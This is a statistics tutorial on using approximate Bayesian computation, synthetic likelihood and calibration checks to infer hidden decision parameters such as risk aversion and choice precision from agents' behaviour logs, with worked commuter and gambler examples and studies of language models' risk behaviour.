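# Inferring an AI agent's hidden decision parameters from its behaviour logs with simulation-based Bayesian methods

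## The problem: hidden parameters, incomplete logs and a likelihood that cannot be computed

Simulation-based Bayesian inference estimates the unknown parameters of a computer model. It is suited to models that can easily generate data but for which nobody can calculate the probability of a given dataset, and it has been used in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. The data can also be a log of an agent's behaviour, from which an analyst wants to infer the quantities behind its choices, such as how heavily it weighs risk, how far ahead it plans or what it finds rewarding.

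In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, selects actions by an internal policy and acts to achieve some objective. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent currently knows into a choice, or into a probability for each possible choice. People and many programs are agents in this sense. A behaviour log records what an agent observed and did, but usually not its internal states. A decision parameter is a number that shapes the agent's choices in a model of that agent.

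A commuter chooses each morning between the bus and her car. The bus always takes 40 minutes. The car takes 25 minutes on a clear day and 50 on a congested one, and the two are equally likely. An app on her phone records the options and her choice, but not how much she dislikes an unpredictable journey. Suppose she values a journey at −(average time + ρ × standard deviation), where times are in minutes and ρ is her risk aversion. The bus is then worth −40 and the car −37.5 − 12.5ρ. At ρ = 0, only the average matters and the car is better by 2.5 minutes. The options tie at ρ = 0.2, and the bus is better above that.

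### Bayes' rule, and a case that needs no simulation

Write θ for the unknown parameters and D for the log. Bayes' rule reads:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) · P(θ) / P(D)

The prior, P(θ), is the analyst's belief about the parameters before seeing the log. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability of the logged behaviour under given parameter values. The posterior, P(θ | D), is the analyst's belief about the parameters after taking the log into account. It is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by P(D) so that it sums to one.

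To get a likelihood, the analyst needs a rule that gives every action a probability. A common one is softmax:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · V(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(b, s))

Here V(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the choice precision, which sets how strongly the agent favours actions it values more. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. When β is large, the agent almost always takes the action it values most. Psychologists also call β the inverse temperature. This differs from a language model's sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities of pieces of text. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on β and the difference in value. For the commuter, the car's value minus the other option's is 2.5 − 12.5ρ, so at β = 0.4 she drives on 73% of mornings if ρ = 0, 50% if ρ = 0.2 and 27% if ρ = 0.4.

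When the log contains the state at every step, the likelihood is a plain product:

P(D | θ) = P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

The full probability of the log also includes factors for the traffic, but these do not depend on θ and cancel. Suppose the app recorded ten such mornings, seven by car and three by bus. The analyst knows that β is 0.4 and assigns equal prior probability to the three values of ρ. The product is 0.00217 for ρ = 0, 0.00098 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.00004 for ρ = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01.

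The likelihood can still be computed when the agent learns, provided the log includes the feedback. In one of the two tasks that Ostwald and colleagues analyse, a two-armed bandit, a player learns by trial and error which of two options is rewarded more often. Their model players update beliefs by a fixed rule, so the analyst can replay the logged choices and rewards, recompute the belief before each choice and multiply the choice probabilities as before. Ordinary Bayesian methods suffice for problems of this kind. The analyst can try a grid of parameter values or run Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that samples parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) introduces such model fitting to beginners.

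### Where the likelihood goes

A likelihood is intractable when a program can draw behaviour from it but nobody can compute its value. The tutorial *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) makes the same distinction: a likelihood-based model gives a probability for any pair of parameters and data, while a simulation-based model is a random program that only produces data. The difficulty can be inherent. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a distribution that can be sampled efficiently but whose density cannot be evaluated efficiently. In the study of behaviour, the usual cause is realism. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) notes that many cognitive models with richer assumptions lack a tractable likelihood. For behaviour logs, intractability has four main sources.

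**Unlogged internal states.** In the other task that Ostwald and colleagues analyse, 59 people each judged 300 times which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The model player receives a noisy internal impression of the contrast difference and answers according to its sign. The experimenter knows the contrast difference on the screen and the button pressed, but not the impression. The probability of a button press is therefore an average over every impression the player might have had. Because the noise is normal and the rule is a simple threshold, that average has a closed form, so a hidden state alone need not make the likelihood impossible to compute. Ostwald and colleagues also estimate the average by sampling impressions, and with few samples the resulting log-likelihood varies between runs.

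The likelihood becomes harder to compute when hidden states carry over. If the commuter's private impression of the traffic today depends on her impression yesterday, the analyst has to average over whole histories of impressions, and the likelihood rarely has a closed form. *Latent Target Score Matching, with an application to Simulation-Based Inference* (Ko and Geffner, 2025) describes "gray-box" simulators of this kind, where the joint probability of the observations and hidden variables is easy to compute but the probability of the observations alone is not.

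**The policy can take too long to compute.** Even when the log is complete, the likelihood can be impractical to compute because the policy changes with the hidden parameter. An agent that plans has a different plan for each planning horizon, and a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) has a different policy for each reward weight. The analyst must therefore solve the planning problem or train the program again to evaluate the likelihood at each new value. If a training run takes a day, a Markov chain of 10,000 steps takes about 27 years. Training is also usually random, so two runs with the same reward weight produce different policies. The likelihood at that weight is then an average over all the policies that training could produce, including those nobody has trained.

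Suppose the app kept only a monthly count, such as ten car journeys in twenty working days. Those ten journeys can fall in 184,756 different orders. If each morning is independent of the others, all the orders are equally probable and a textbook formula gives the likelihood. But if a jam makes the commuter wary of driving the next day, the orders differ in probability, and so do the patterns of clear and congested driving days within each order. The likelihood is then a sum over about 189 million histories for a single month. Unless the model's structure lets a program merge histories, adding months soon makes the sum too large to compute.

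**Reasoning that nobody kept.** Many language models write out a stretch of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they act. Let x be everything in the model's input, z the trace and a the action. Then:

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | x, z)

The model supplies both factors on the right for any one trace, but the sum over all traces is intractable. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) noted that the calculation means averaging over a vast set of possible rationales. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Even with only two plausible tokens at each step, 300 steps allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ traces. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in specially reserved tokens instead of words, and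 the sum over those sequences is also intractable.

An outside analyst usually cannot recover the actual trace from the log. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also displays only a summary of a model's thinking, and developers may receive no thinking text at all. Switching the reasoning off and reading the action's probability directly does not solve the problem, because the probability of an answer without thinking is a different quantity from the sum above, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes explicit.

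An analyst with access to the model can estimate the sum. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes it as an average over traces drawn from the model, so in principle the analyst can run the model many times on the same input. One common action needs few runs. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 would need tens of thousands if the analyst simply counted how often it occurred, and the count would have to be repeated for every step of the log and every parameter value under consideration. Estimation is harder still for agents that use tools, because the hidden trace from one step can become part of the input to the next. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers pass earlier reasoning back to the model between tool calls, and Anthropic supplies an encrypted copy of it for the same purpose. When earlier reasoning is passed back, the analyst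 must again sum over histories.

### Two kinds of simulator

In all four situations we can still simulate behaviour and compare it with the log, and every simulation-based method relies on this. Approximate Bayesian computation keeps the parameter values whose simulated behaviour is close to the log, while synthetic likelihood and neural estimators use the simulations in other ways. All of these methods need a simulator, a program that generates behaviour from given parameter values. For AI agents, "simulator" can mean two rather different things.

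The simulator may be a parameterised model of the agent, such as the commuter's formula with its ρ and β. The analyst writes the model, so every parameter has a definite meaning, and simulations tend to need little compute. The risk is misspecification, where no parameter value makes the simulator behave like the real agent. For example, if the commuter drives whenever it rains but the formula ignores rain, the method will still return a posterior for ρ.

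The simulator may also be the agent itself, run under known settings. An analyst can prompt a language model to be increasingly cautious, or train copies of it with different reward weights, and see which setting produces behaviour like that in the log. The analyst then doesn't have to guess how the agent works internally. But the posterior is a distribution over these settings, so it is informative only if the logged agent was operating under a setting similar to one of them.

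The distinction matters because a language model has no built-in risk-aversion parameter. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned weights, none of which is the ρ of a utility formula. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that no single ρ would describe a model's choices. In the study, models chose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles. Claude Opus 5 would accept a sure amount about 5% below a gamble's expected value when that value was $10, and roughly 15% below when it was $10 million. In gambles with an expected value of ten tokens, Kimi K3 switched to the sure option 1.82 tokens earlier when choosing on behalf of a person than when choosing for itself. Even consistent choices do not determine what the parameter means, because someone may turn down a gamble either because she dislikes risk or because she has little use for the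 larger prize. The study did not attempt to separate these two explanations.

A language model's reported risk aversion is either a parameter in a statistical model of its behaviour or a setting that somebody chose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In its statistical model, each test question has a band of suitable risk aversion, and the probability of success is high when the parameter θ lies inside the band and falls on either side. This likelihood is explicit because θ describes a curve through right and wrong answers, which requires no sum over reasoning traces. The settings were seven graded system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), running from −3 to +3. The instructed level and the fitted θ correlated at 0.9 or better for most combinations of model and trait, but at 0.41 for risk aversion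 in one small Qwen model, so the fitted value does not always follow the instructed one closely.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, found something like a dial for risk aversion inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, most of them inactive at any moment, and labelled one feature Risk Aversion. When they turned it up, the probability of choosing a risky investment changed smoothly. Prompts asking the model to be "1%", "2%" or "3% more risk-averse" made the probability jump, and prompting for risk aversion also disturbed unrelated concepts. Under strong enough prompts, the model even picked the less valuable of two equally risky projects, which no degree of risk aversion can justify. The feature is a far better dial than the prompt, but researchers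 had to find and adjust it, and its strength is not a coefficient in a formula for how the model chooses without intervention.

### Identifiability and weak information

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different distributions of behaviour, so that unlimited data could tell them apart. The commuter's β and ρ are not identifiable if every morning offers the same bus and the same car, because her choices then depend only on the product β(2.5 − 12.5ρ). A commuter with β = 0.4 and ρ = 0 and another with β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1 both get a product of 1, so both drive on 73% of mornings, and no number of such mornings could tell them apart.

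A different sort of morning would tell the two commuters apart. Suppose roadworks make the car journey either 20 or 70 minutes. The commuter who is indifferent to risk now drives 12% of the time and the other almost never (0.25%), so a few dozen mornings are enough to distinguish them. Suppose instead that the only variation is a slightly faster clear day, 24 minutes instead of 25. The two commuters then drive on 76.9% and 79.6% of those mornings. The parameters are identifiable in principle, but it would take about 900 of the new mornings before the gap was twice the sampling error. A parameter is weakly informed when a log of realistic size barely narrows its plausible range, even if it is identifiable. More data of the same kind will eventually narrow that range, whereas a parameter that is not identifiable needs a different kind of data.

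The failure can take several forms. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) simulate throwing a ball at an unknown angle and record only the distance. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one but nothing in between, so the posterior has two peaks, and a single best estimate would miss one of them. More often, the posterior is a ridge along which changes in one parameter compensate for changes in another. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which concerns models of brain activity, recommends checking combinations of parameters as well as single ones, because the data may tightly constrain the ratio of two parameters without tightly constraining either one.

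Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report an extreme case in which OpenAI's model o1 was given the strongest instruction to be prudent about matters it did not know. The fitted θ was −13.68 with an uncertainty of ±393.09, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3, and they label the fit unidentified. Their curve is nearly flat that far outside the bands, so a θ of −13 and a θ of −30 predict almost the same answers.

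### Four tests of success

A posterior alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found an agent's parameters. There are four tests, and an analysis can pass one while failing another.

To test recovery of known values, the analyst picks parameter values, simulates logs from them, runs the inference and checks whether it returns those values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* simulated 200 datasets with random parameters and found correlations between true and recovered values of 0.948 for the learning rate and 0.996 for a second parameter. High correlations are encouraging, but a method that always returned double the true value would also have a correlation of 1. Recovery also depends heavily on the model. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* simulated data from a range of learning models and tried to identify which model had produced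 them. Models with fewer parameters were generally easier to identify, and separate learning rates for wins and losses seemed to make identification particularly difficult.

A single simulated log is not enough, and Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain why with a small example. The true value is 0, the prior and the noise both have variance 1, and the observation happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior is centred on 1.05, well away from the truth. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 would have the same centre and a much wider spread, so the truth would sit comfortably inside and the faulty program would seem the better of the two. (They give the correct posterior's standard deviation as 0.5. It should be 0.71, which makes the example less dramatic but leaves the point standing.)

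**Posterior contraction** measures how much the log narrowed the prior, commonly as one minus the ratio of posterior variance to prior variance. Zero means the log did not narrow the prior at all, and a value near one means it removed almost all of the prior uncertainty about the parameter. The ten mornings in the commuter's log give a contraction of 0.63 if β is known, and would give a lower value if β were also unknown. Contraction shows directly when a log carries little information about a parameter, but not whether the posterior has narrowed around the right value.

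**Calibration.** If an analyst's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, the posterior is calibrated. Simulation-based calibration (SBC), the procedure that Talts and colleagues introduced, checks this across the whole prior:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a log from that value.
3. Run the inference on the simulated log and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws fall below the value from step 1. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.
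5. Repeat with fresh values, perhaps 400 times, and plot a histogram of the ranks for each parameter.

If the inference is correct, the histogram of ranks should be flat apart from random variation. Given the simulated log, the value that produced it is a draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the other 99 draws. With 400 repetitions in 20 bins, each bin should hold about 20 ranks. A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide on average, and a U shape means that they are too narrow. If the ranks pile up at the high end, the posterior draws are too low.

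Deistler and colleagues warn that a method that ignores the log and returns the prior passes SBC perfectly, so calibration needs to be checked together with contraction. SBC also examines one parameter at a time, so it can miss a wrong correlation between two of them, and errors that cancel across simulated logs may not appear. A more serious limitation is that every log in the procedure comes from the simulator. Talts and colleagues state that SBC tests the computation and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026), a study of social simulators, applies all three checks described so far and concludes only that they show the parameters are recoverable under the specified simulator. It leaves open whether real data identify them.

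**Prediction of new behaviour.** The posterior also has to be checked against real behaviour. The simplest way is a posterior predictive check, which draws parameters from the posterior, simulates behaviour from them and compares the results with the log. This catches gross misfits, but a posterior that had collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might still pass. Predicting behaviour that was not used in the fit is harder, and harder still in circumstances unlike those of the log. For example, a ρ fitted to Claude Opus 5's $10 gambles would understate its caution at $10 million.

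Good prediction does not show that the hidden parameters have been recovered either. The two commuters who both drive on 73% of ordinary mornings are equally easy to predict until the roadworks begin. In the study by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, information about propensities improved forecasts of which questions a model would answer correctly on benchmarks left out of the training data. The gain was 0.019 in AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a random success above a random failure, and it appeared for ten of the twelve models. On new questions from benchmarks already in the training data, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance. In both cases the forecaster used annotations of how far each question called on caution or other traits, not the fitted θ of the model answering it. The improvement is therefore evidence that the scale measures something real in the questions,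 but only indirect evidence that any particular model's θ is right.

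## A simulated gambler whose log keeps only totals: ABC and synthetic likelihood

An agent chooses 100 times between a sure payment of 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. It values an amount of money x as x to the power r, so the sure payment is worth 4^r and the gamble 0.5 × 10^r. At r = 1 only the average matters and the gamble wins by 5 to 4. Below 1, each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before, and the gamble loses some of its appeal. The two options tie at r = 0.756. The agent follows the softmax rule with choice precision b, so its probability of gambling is:

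p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (0.5 × 10^r − 4^r)))

The log keeps only a total: the agent gambled 70 times. The analyst wants r and b.

In this case nobody needs to simulate anything. The choices are independent, so the likelihood is the binomial formula:

P(70 | r, b) = C(100, 70) · p⁷⁰ · (1 − p)³⁰

Here C(100, 70) is the number of possible sequences of 100 choices that contain exactly 70 gambles. The methods below don't use this formula, but we can use it to check how close they come to the right answer.

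### Rejection ABC

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) comes from population genetics, where researchers could simulate the ancestry of a sample of genes but could not compute its likelihood. *On the minimax-rate optimality of approximate Bayesian computation in nonparametric problems* (2026) traces it to work by Tavaré and colleagues in 1997 and Pritchard and colleagues in 1999. The basic version, rejection ABC, goes like this for the gambler:

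1. Draw r and b from the prior. Let r be uniform between 0.5 and 1, and b uniform between 0 and 20.
2. Simulate 100 choices with those values and count the gambles.
3. Take the difference between this count and 70.
4. Keep the pair (r, b) if the difference is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until enough pairs remain to describe a distribution.

Four draws might turn out as follows.

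| r | b | Probability of gambling | Simulated gambles | Difference from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 18% | 16 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 99.98% | 100 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 71% | 73 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 65% | 70 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 5 the analyst keeps the last two pairs, and with a tolerance of zero only the last. That pair predicts 65 gambles in 100, but an agent that gambles 65% of the time will sometimes gamble 70 times. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sisson, Fan and Beaumont, 2018) explains that this works because the chance that a simulation reproduces the data exactly is the likelihood. The pair (1, 0.85) produces exactly 70 gambles in 8.7% of simulations and the pair (0.8, 5) in 4.9%. At zero tolerance the analyst therefore keeps (1, 0.85) about 1.8 times as often as (0.8, 5), which is the ratio given by Bayes' rule.

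Turner and Van Zandt (2012), in *A tutorial on approximate Bayesian computation*, tested this on an almost identical problem. Their simulated listener had to detect a tone in noise and was right 70% of the time, and they tried to infer that percentage from the number of correct answers. They collected 10,000 values whose simulations matched that number exactly, and the distribution of these values was almost indistinguishable from the true posterior. This took about five seconds for the shortest of three experiments and more than five minutes for the longest, because exact matches become rarer as the number of trials grows.

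### The price of a small tolerance

For the gambler, about one draw in 230 matches the log exactly, about one in 20 comes within 5 gambles, and about one in ten comes within 10. A wider tolerance therefore requires fewer simulations, but it makes the estimate less precise. Among the pairs the analyst keeps, the standard deviation of the gambling probability is about 4.6 percentage points at zero tolerance, 5.5 at a tolerance of 5 and 7.5 at a tolerance of 10.

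Sisson and colleagues explain the extra width using a count of 112 impurities in a slice of steel. Exact matching accepted 0.5% of 5 million draws. Tolerances of 10 and 20 raised the acceptance rate to 10.5% and 20.5%, and the posterior kept roughly the right centre but became too wide. They prove that the result is a weighted average of the exact posteriors for all the counts within the tolerance. An analyst who accepts any simulated total from 65 to 75 gambles is therefore averaging eleven posteriors, ten of which are for totals other than the observed one.

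Many analysts run a fixed number of simulations and keep the nearest ones instead of choosing a number for the tolerance. The tolerance is then the distance from the log to the farthest simulation kept. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) describes this variant as the usual practice. It makes the computing time predictable, but analysts still need to check the distance, because the nearest 1% of simulations can all be far from the log.

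### What to compare

Suppose the log had kept the order of the 100 choices. Even a simulated agent with a gambling probability of exactly 70% would reproduce the whole sequence only about three times in 10²⁷ runs. Comparing totals makes the problem manageable and loses no information here, because every order of 70 gambles and 30 sure payments is equally probable whatever r and b are. Statisticians call a summary statistic sufficient when it carries all the information in the data about the parameters.

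The total may not be enough under a different model. If the agent became bolder after a win, the order of its choices would carry information that the total omits, and the analyst would want a second summary, such as the number of gambles that immediately followed a win. Frazier, Drovandi and Nott (2023) note in *Bayesian Synthetic Likelihood* that most intractable models have no short sufficient summary. ABC then approximates the posterior given the summaries, and shrinking the tolerance to zero does not recover the information they omit.

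ABC can do worse when it compares the full data than when it compares a few summaries. Sisson and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a flexible four-parameter distribution with known values, then ran ABC twice with 100,000 draws, each time keeping the 0.5% whose simulations were nearest the data. The accepted draws were far from the true values when they compared all 1,000 numbers, but centred on them when they compared four summaries, each designed to track one parameter. In a thousand dimensions, almost no simulation is close to the data, even with the right parameters, so being among the nearest 0.5% is little evidence that a draw's parameters are right.

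There is no general recipe for picking summaries. Carrella (2021), in *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, points out that a large set of summaries usually contains noisy, useless or duplicate entries that make the estimates worse. One remedy, semi-automatic ABC, uses some of the simulations to fit a regression that predicts each parameter from all the summaries, then uses the predictions as the new summaries, one per parameter. Carrella compared nine estimation methods, including semi-automatic ABC, on 41 simulation models and found that none was best for most of the models. Choosing the right method for a given model improved the estimates more than running four times as many simulations did.

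### Regression adjustment and sequential ABC

A simulation that misses by a few gambles still carries information, and regression adjustment uses it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the analyst knows that r = 1 and only b is unknown. Among the accepted simulations, those with higher b tend to have more gambles, by about one gamble for each 0.048 of b. A simulation with b = 1.00 that produced 74 gambles overshot by four, so the analyst moves its b down by 4 × 0.048, to 0.81. In general, with θ for the parameter and s for the summary:

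adjusted θ = θ − slope × (simulated s − observed s)

With this correction, the analyst can use a wider tolerance and get the same accuracy. Beaumont and colleagues introduced the method in 2002, in the paper that gave ABC its name. Their version also gives closer simulations more weight. The correction assumes that the relation between parameter and summary is roughly a straight line within the tolerance. The subtraction can also move a value outside the prior's range, for instance taking an r of 0.99 above 1. *Estimating demographic parameters from large-scale population genomic data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* avoids this by transforming the parameters so that they stay within their limits.

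Regression adjustment makes better use of simulations that have already run, while sequential ABC improves the choice of what to simulate next. Just over half of the prior draws have r below 0.756, where the agent prefers the sure payment and gambles less than half the time, and nearly all the simulations from those draws are wasted. A sequential analyst starts with a generous tolerance, say 20, and keeps a few thousand parameter pairs. She then picks pairs from this pool, nudges each one at random, simulates again and applies a tolerance of 10, then 5, and so on, so that each round searches near the values accepted in the previous one.

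Because the nudged pairs no longer come from the prior, the analyst weights each accepted pair by its prior density divided by the density with which the procedure proposed it. Turner and Van Zandt recount that an early sequential algorithm used weights that did not converge to the true posterior, and that Beaumont and colleagues corrected this in 2009. Newer versions also pick the tolerances automatically. In each round, the version in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) discards a fixed fraction of the pairs, those with the largest distances, and uses the largest remaining distance as the next tolerance. It stops when the tolerance reaches a set minimum, when acceptances become too rare or when it runs out of rounds. All of this matters a great deal when one simulation takes minutes, but not much for a simulator as quick as the gambler.

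### Synthetic likelihood

ABC treats each simulation as a hit or a miss. Synthetic likelihood uses a batch of simulations at the same parameter values to estimate the whole distribution of the summary, on the assumption that it is normal. At (1, 0.85), suppose the analyst simulates 200 logs and finds a mean m of 69.6 gambles and a standard deviation s of 4.4. She then evaluates the normal density at the observed 70:

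exp(−(70 − m)² / (2s²)) / (s · √(2π)) = 0.090

The exact binomial likelihood is 0.087. Most of the small gap comes from using only 200 logs. With unlimited simulations, the normal density would also be 0.087, because the total of 100 independent choices is close to normal when p is well away from 0 and 1. The approximation is worse in the tails. For an agent that gambles 80% of the time, the normal density at 70 is 0.0044, while the binomial probability is 0.0052.

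To get a posterior, the analyst uses this estimate in place of the likelihood in a Markov chain Monte Carlo run. At each step she proposes a new pair, simulates another 200 logs, and moves to the new pair with a probability that depends on how its prior times synthetic likelihood compares with the current pair's. A chain of 10,000 steps needs two million simulated logs. Rejection ABC with that many logs would return nearly 9,000 exact matches, so synthetic likelihood doesn't reduce the amount of simulation needed for a single count.

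It was made for harder data. Wood (2010), in *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems*, introduced it for animal populations whose numbers fluctuate chaotically, and the standard illustration is the Ricker model:

Nₜ₊₁ = g · Nₜ · exp(−Nₜ + eₜ)

N is the scaled population, g is its growth rate and e is random noise. The ecologist sees only a noisy count of animals, whose average is proportional to N. When g is high, a tiny difference in the starting population soon produces a completely different series, so comparing simulated and real counts year by year doesn't work even with the right parameters. Wood instead compared features of the series that stay stable. According to Poldrack's online textbook *Better Code, Better Science*, these include the mean population, the number of zero counts, the autocovariances (how strongly counts a few steps apart move together)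 and the coefficients of two regressions that describe how the counts change. When there are several summaries, the analyst fits a mean for each and one covariance matrix for all of them. Wood applied the method to classic laboratory experiments on blowflies.

Wood's inference was not Bayesian, and Frazier and colleagues credit Price and colleagues (2018) with the first detailed study of the Bayesian version. That version estimates the mean and variance from a limited number of simulations, so its likelihood is noisy. Price and colleagues showed that the Markov chain still converges to a definite posterior, built from the average of the noisy normal densities, and that the number of simulations per step often has little effect on that posterior. Too few simulations make the chain inefficient, though, and the number needed grows with the square of the number of summaries unless the analyst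 first removes the correlations between them. The method requires no tolerance and handles many summaries better than basic ABC does, but Frazier and colleagues report that it performs similarly to ABC with regression adjustment.

Synthetic likelihood assumes that the summaries are roughly normal, and the gambler can violate that assumption. At r = 0.9 and b = 20 it gambles 99.994% of the time. If the analyst simulates 50 logs with these values, there is about a three in four chance that every log will contain 100 gambles, which makes the variance zero and the normal density undefined. If one log contains 99 gambles and the rest contain 100, the fitted normal has a mean of 99.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Its density at an observed count of 99 is about 10⁻¹⁰, although the true probability is about 0.6%, so the analyst would wrongly rule out these parameter values after a single slip.

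More simulations do not solve this, because a normal curve cannot match a lopsided distribution. Statisticians have proposed more flexible replacements, including one that estimates the shape of each summary's distribution separately and uses a normal model only for the dependence between summaries. *Bayesian inference using synthetic likelihood* (2019) develops narrower adjustments, meant for a misspecified model, and states that they are justified only when a central limit theorem holds for the summaries, meaning that their distribution becomes normal as the data grow. For a summary such as the gambler's count near 100%, rejection ABC is safer because it makes no assumption about the distribution's shape.

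### One count cannot fix two parameters

So far the question has been whether a method approximates the posterior well. For the gambler the posterior itself is the bigger problem. Consider three agents:

| r | b | Value of gamble minus sure 4 | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 6.87 | 0.12 | 70% |

The first is indifferent to risk and fairly careless. The third is cautious enough to find the gamble only slightly better, but it acts on slight differences very consistently. As with the two commuters on ordinary mornings, precision times the difference in value is the same for all three (0.85), so a longer log of the same choice would not separate them. The three agents lie on a curve that starts at r = 1, b = 0.85, and along it b rises without limit as r falls towards 0.756. Any correct method returns a posterior with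 a ridge along this curve.

The log determines where the ridge lies and how wide it is, but the prior determines how probability spreads along it. With b uniform between 0 and 20, the posterior probability that r exceeds 0.9 is 16%. If b is instead uniform on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 20, with everything else unchanged, that probability is 44%. Both results are correct for their priors. At r = 1, values of b from roughly 0.6 to 1.1 predict about 70 gambles, while at r = 0.8 the range is about 5 to 9. The uniform prior gives more probability to the second range because it is wider, but the two are about equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so the other prior gives them about the same probability.

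Two of the usual checks would not reveal the problem. Both analyses would pass simulation-based calibration, because each computes the right posterior for its own prior. Posterior contraction for r also looks good, at about 0.8 in both cases, but almost all of it comes from excluding values below 0.756, since an agent that prefers the sure payment does not gamble 70 times in 100. We can learn only one thing about r from the log, which is that the agent is not very risk-averse. A plot of the accepted pairs would show the ridge.

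Fixing either parameter makes it possible to estimate the other. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves that once the values of the options are known, choice precision is identifiable from any menu on which they differ. With r fixed at 1, the estimate of b from the log is 0.86, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. But fixing r hides the ambiguity, because an analyst who fixes it at 0.9 will get twice the choice precision with an equally good fit. Two agents with different fitted values of b may actually differ in r.

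Psychologists meet this trade-off in much richer models than that of the gambler. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strongly correlated parameters are hard to interpret, and those of the value function and the choice rule are a typical example. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* makes a similar point about patients who seem to find rewards less rewarding, since valuing a reward less and choosing more noisily can have the same effect on behaviour.

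Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, found a problem that remains even when choice precision is known. In their example, an agent chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and 21 with probability 10%. The agent has a standard utility function that flattens as risk aversion rises. At first it gambles less as its risk aversion increases. Beyond a coefficient of about 0.32 it gambles more, with the probability rising back towards 50%, because the utility function is so flat that the two options hardly differ in value and softmax chooses between them almost at random. Any gambling rate between 33% and 50% therefore fits two degrees of risk aversion, and a rate below 33%, however low, cannot yield an estimate above 0.32. They prove that this reversal occurs for every such pair of gambles under the two most common utility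 functions.

One response is to value each option at the sure amount of money the agent would accept in its place. For comparisons with a sure payment, this stops the gambling rate from rising with risk aversion, but it does not remove the gambler's ridge. The gamble is then worth 5.00, 4.63 and 4.20 at r = 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and precisions of 0.85, 1.35 and 4.1 respectively again give a gambling rate of 70%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) instead uses only utility functions in which the risk parameter enters linearly. This prevents differences in value from vanishing as risk aversion grows, but separating the risk parameter from choice precision still takes more than one menu.

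Such failures also occur outside constructed examples. Of the 41 models that Carrella tested, 21 were published agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. About half of those 21 had at least one parameter that none of the methods could recover from simulated data.

### A second menu

The gambler needs to face a different kind of choice, so the same agent, with the same r and b, now chooses another 100 times between the gamble and a sure payment of 2. The gamble is now clearly better for all three agents, but by different amounts relative to their precision, so they take it about 93%, 97% and 99.99% of the time. The table gives the binomial likelihood of three possible results.

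| Gambles in 100 new choices | r = 1, b = 0.85 | r = 0.9, b = 1.73 | r = 0.8, b = 6.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0.154 | 0.010 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 97 | 0.042 | 0.219 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.075 | 0.994 |

If the agent gambles 93 times, the evidence favours the first pair over the second by about 15 to 1 and rules out the third. If it gambles 97 times, the evidence favours the second pair over the first by only about 5 to 1. A few sure payments are enough to rule out the third pair, because an agent with those values almost never passes up the gamble.

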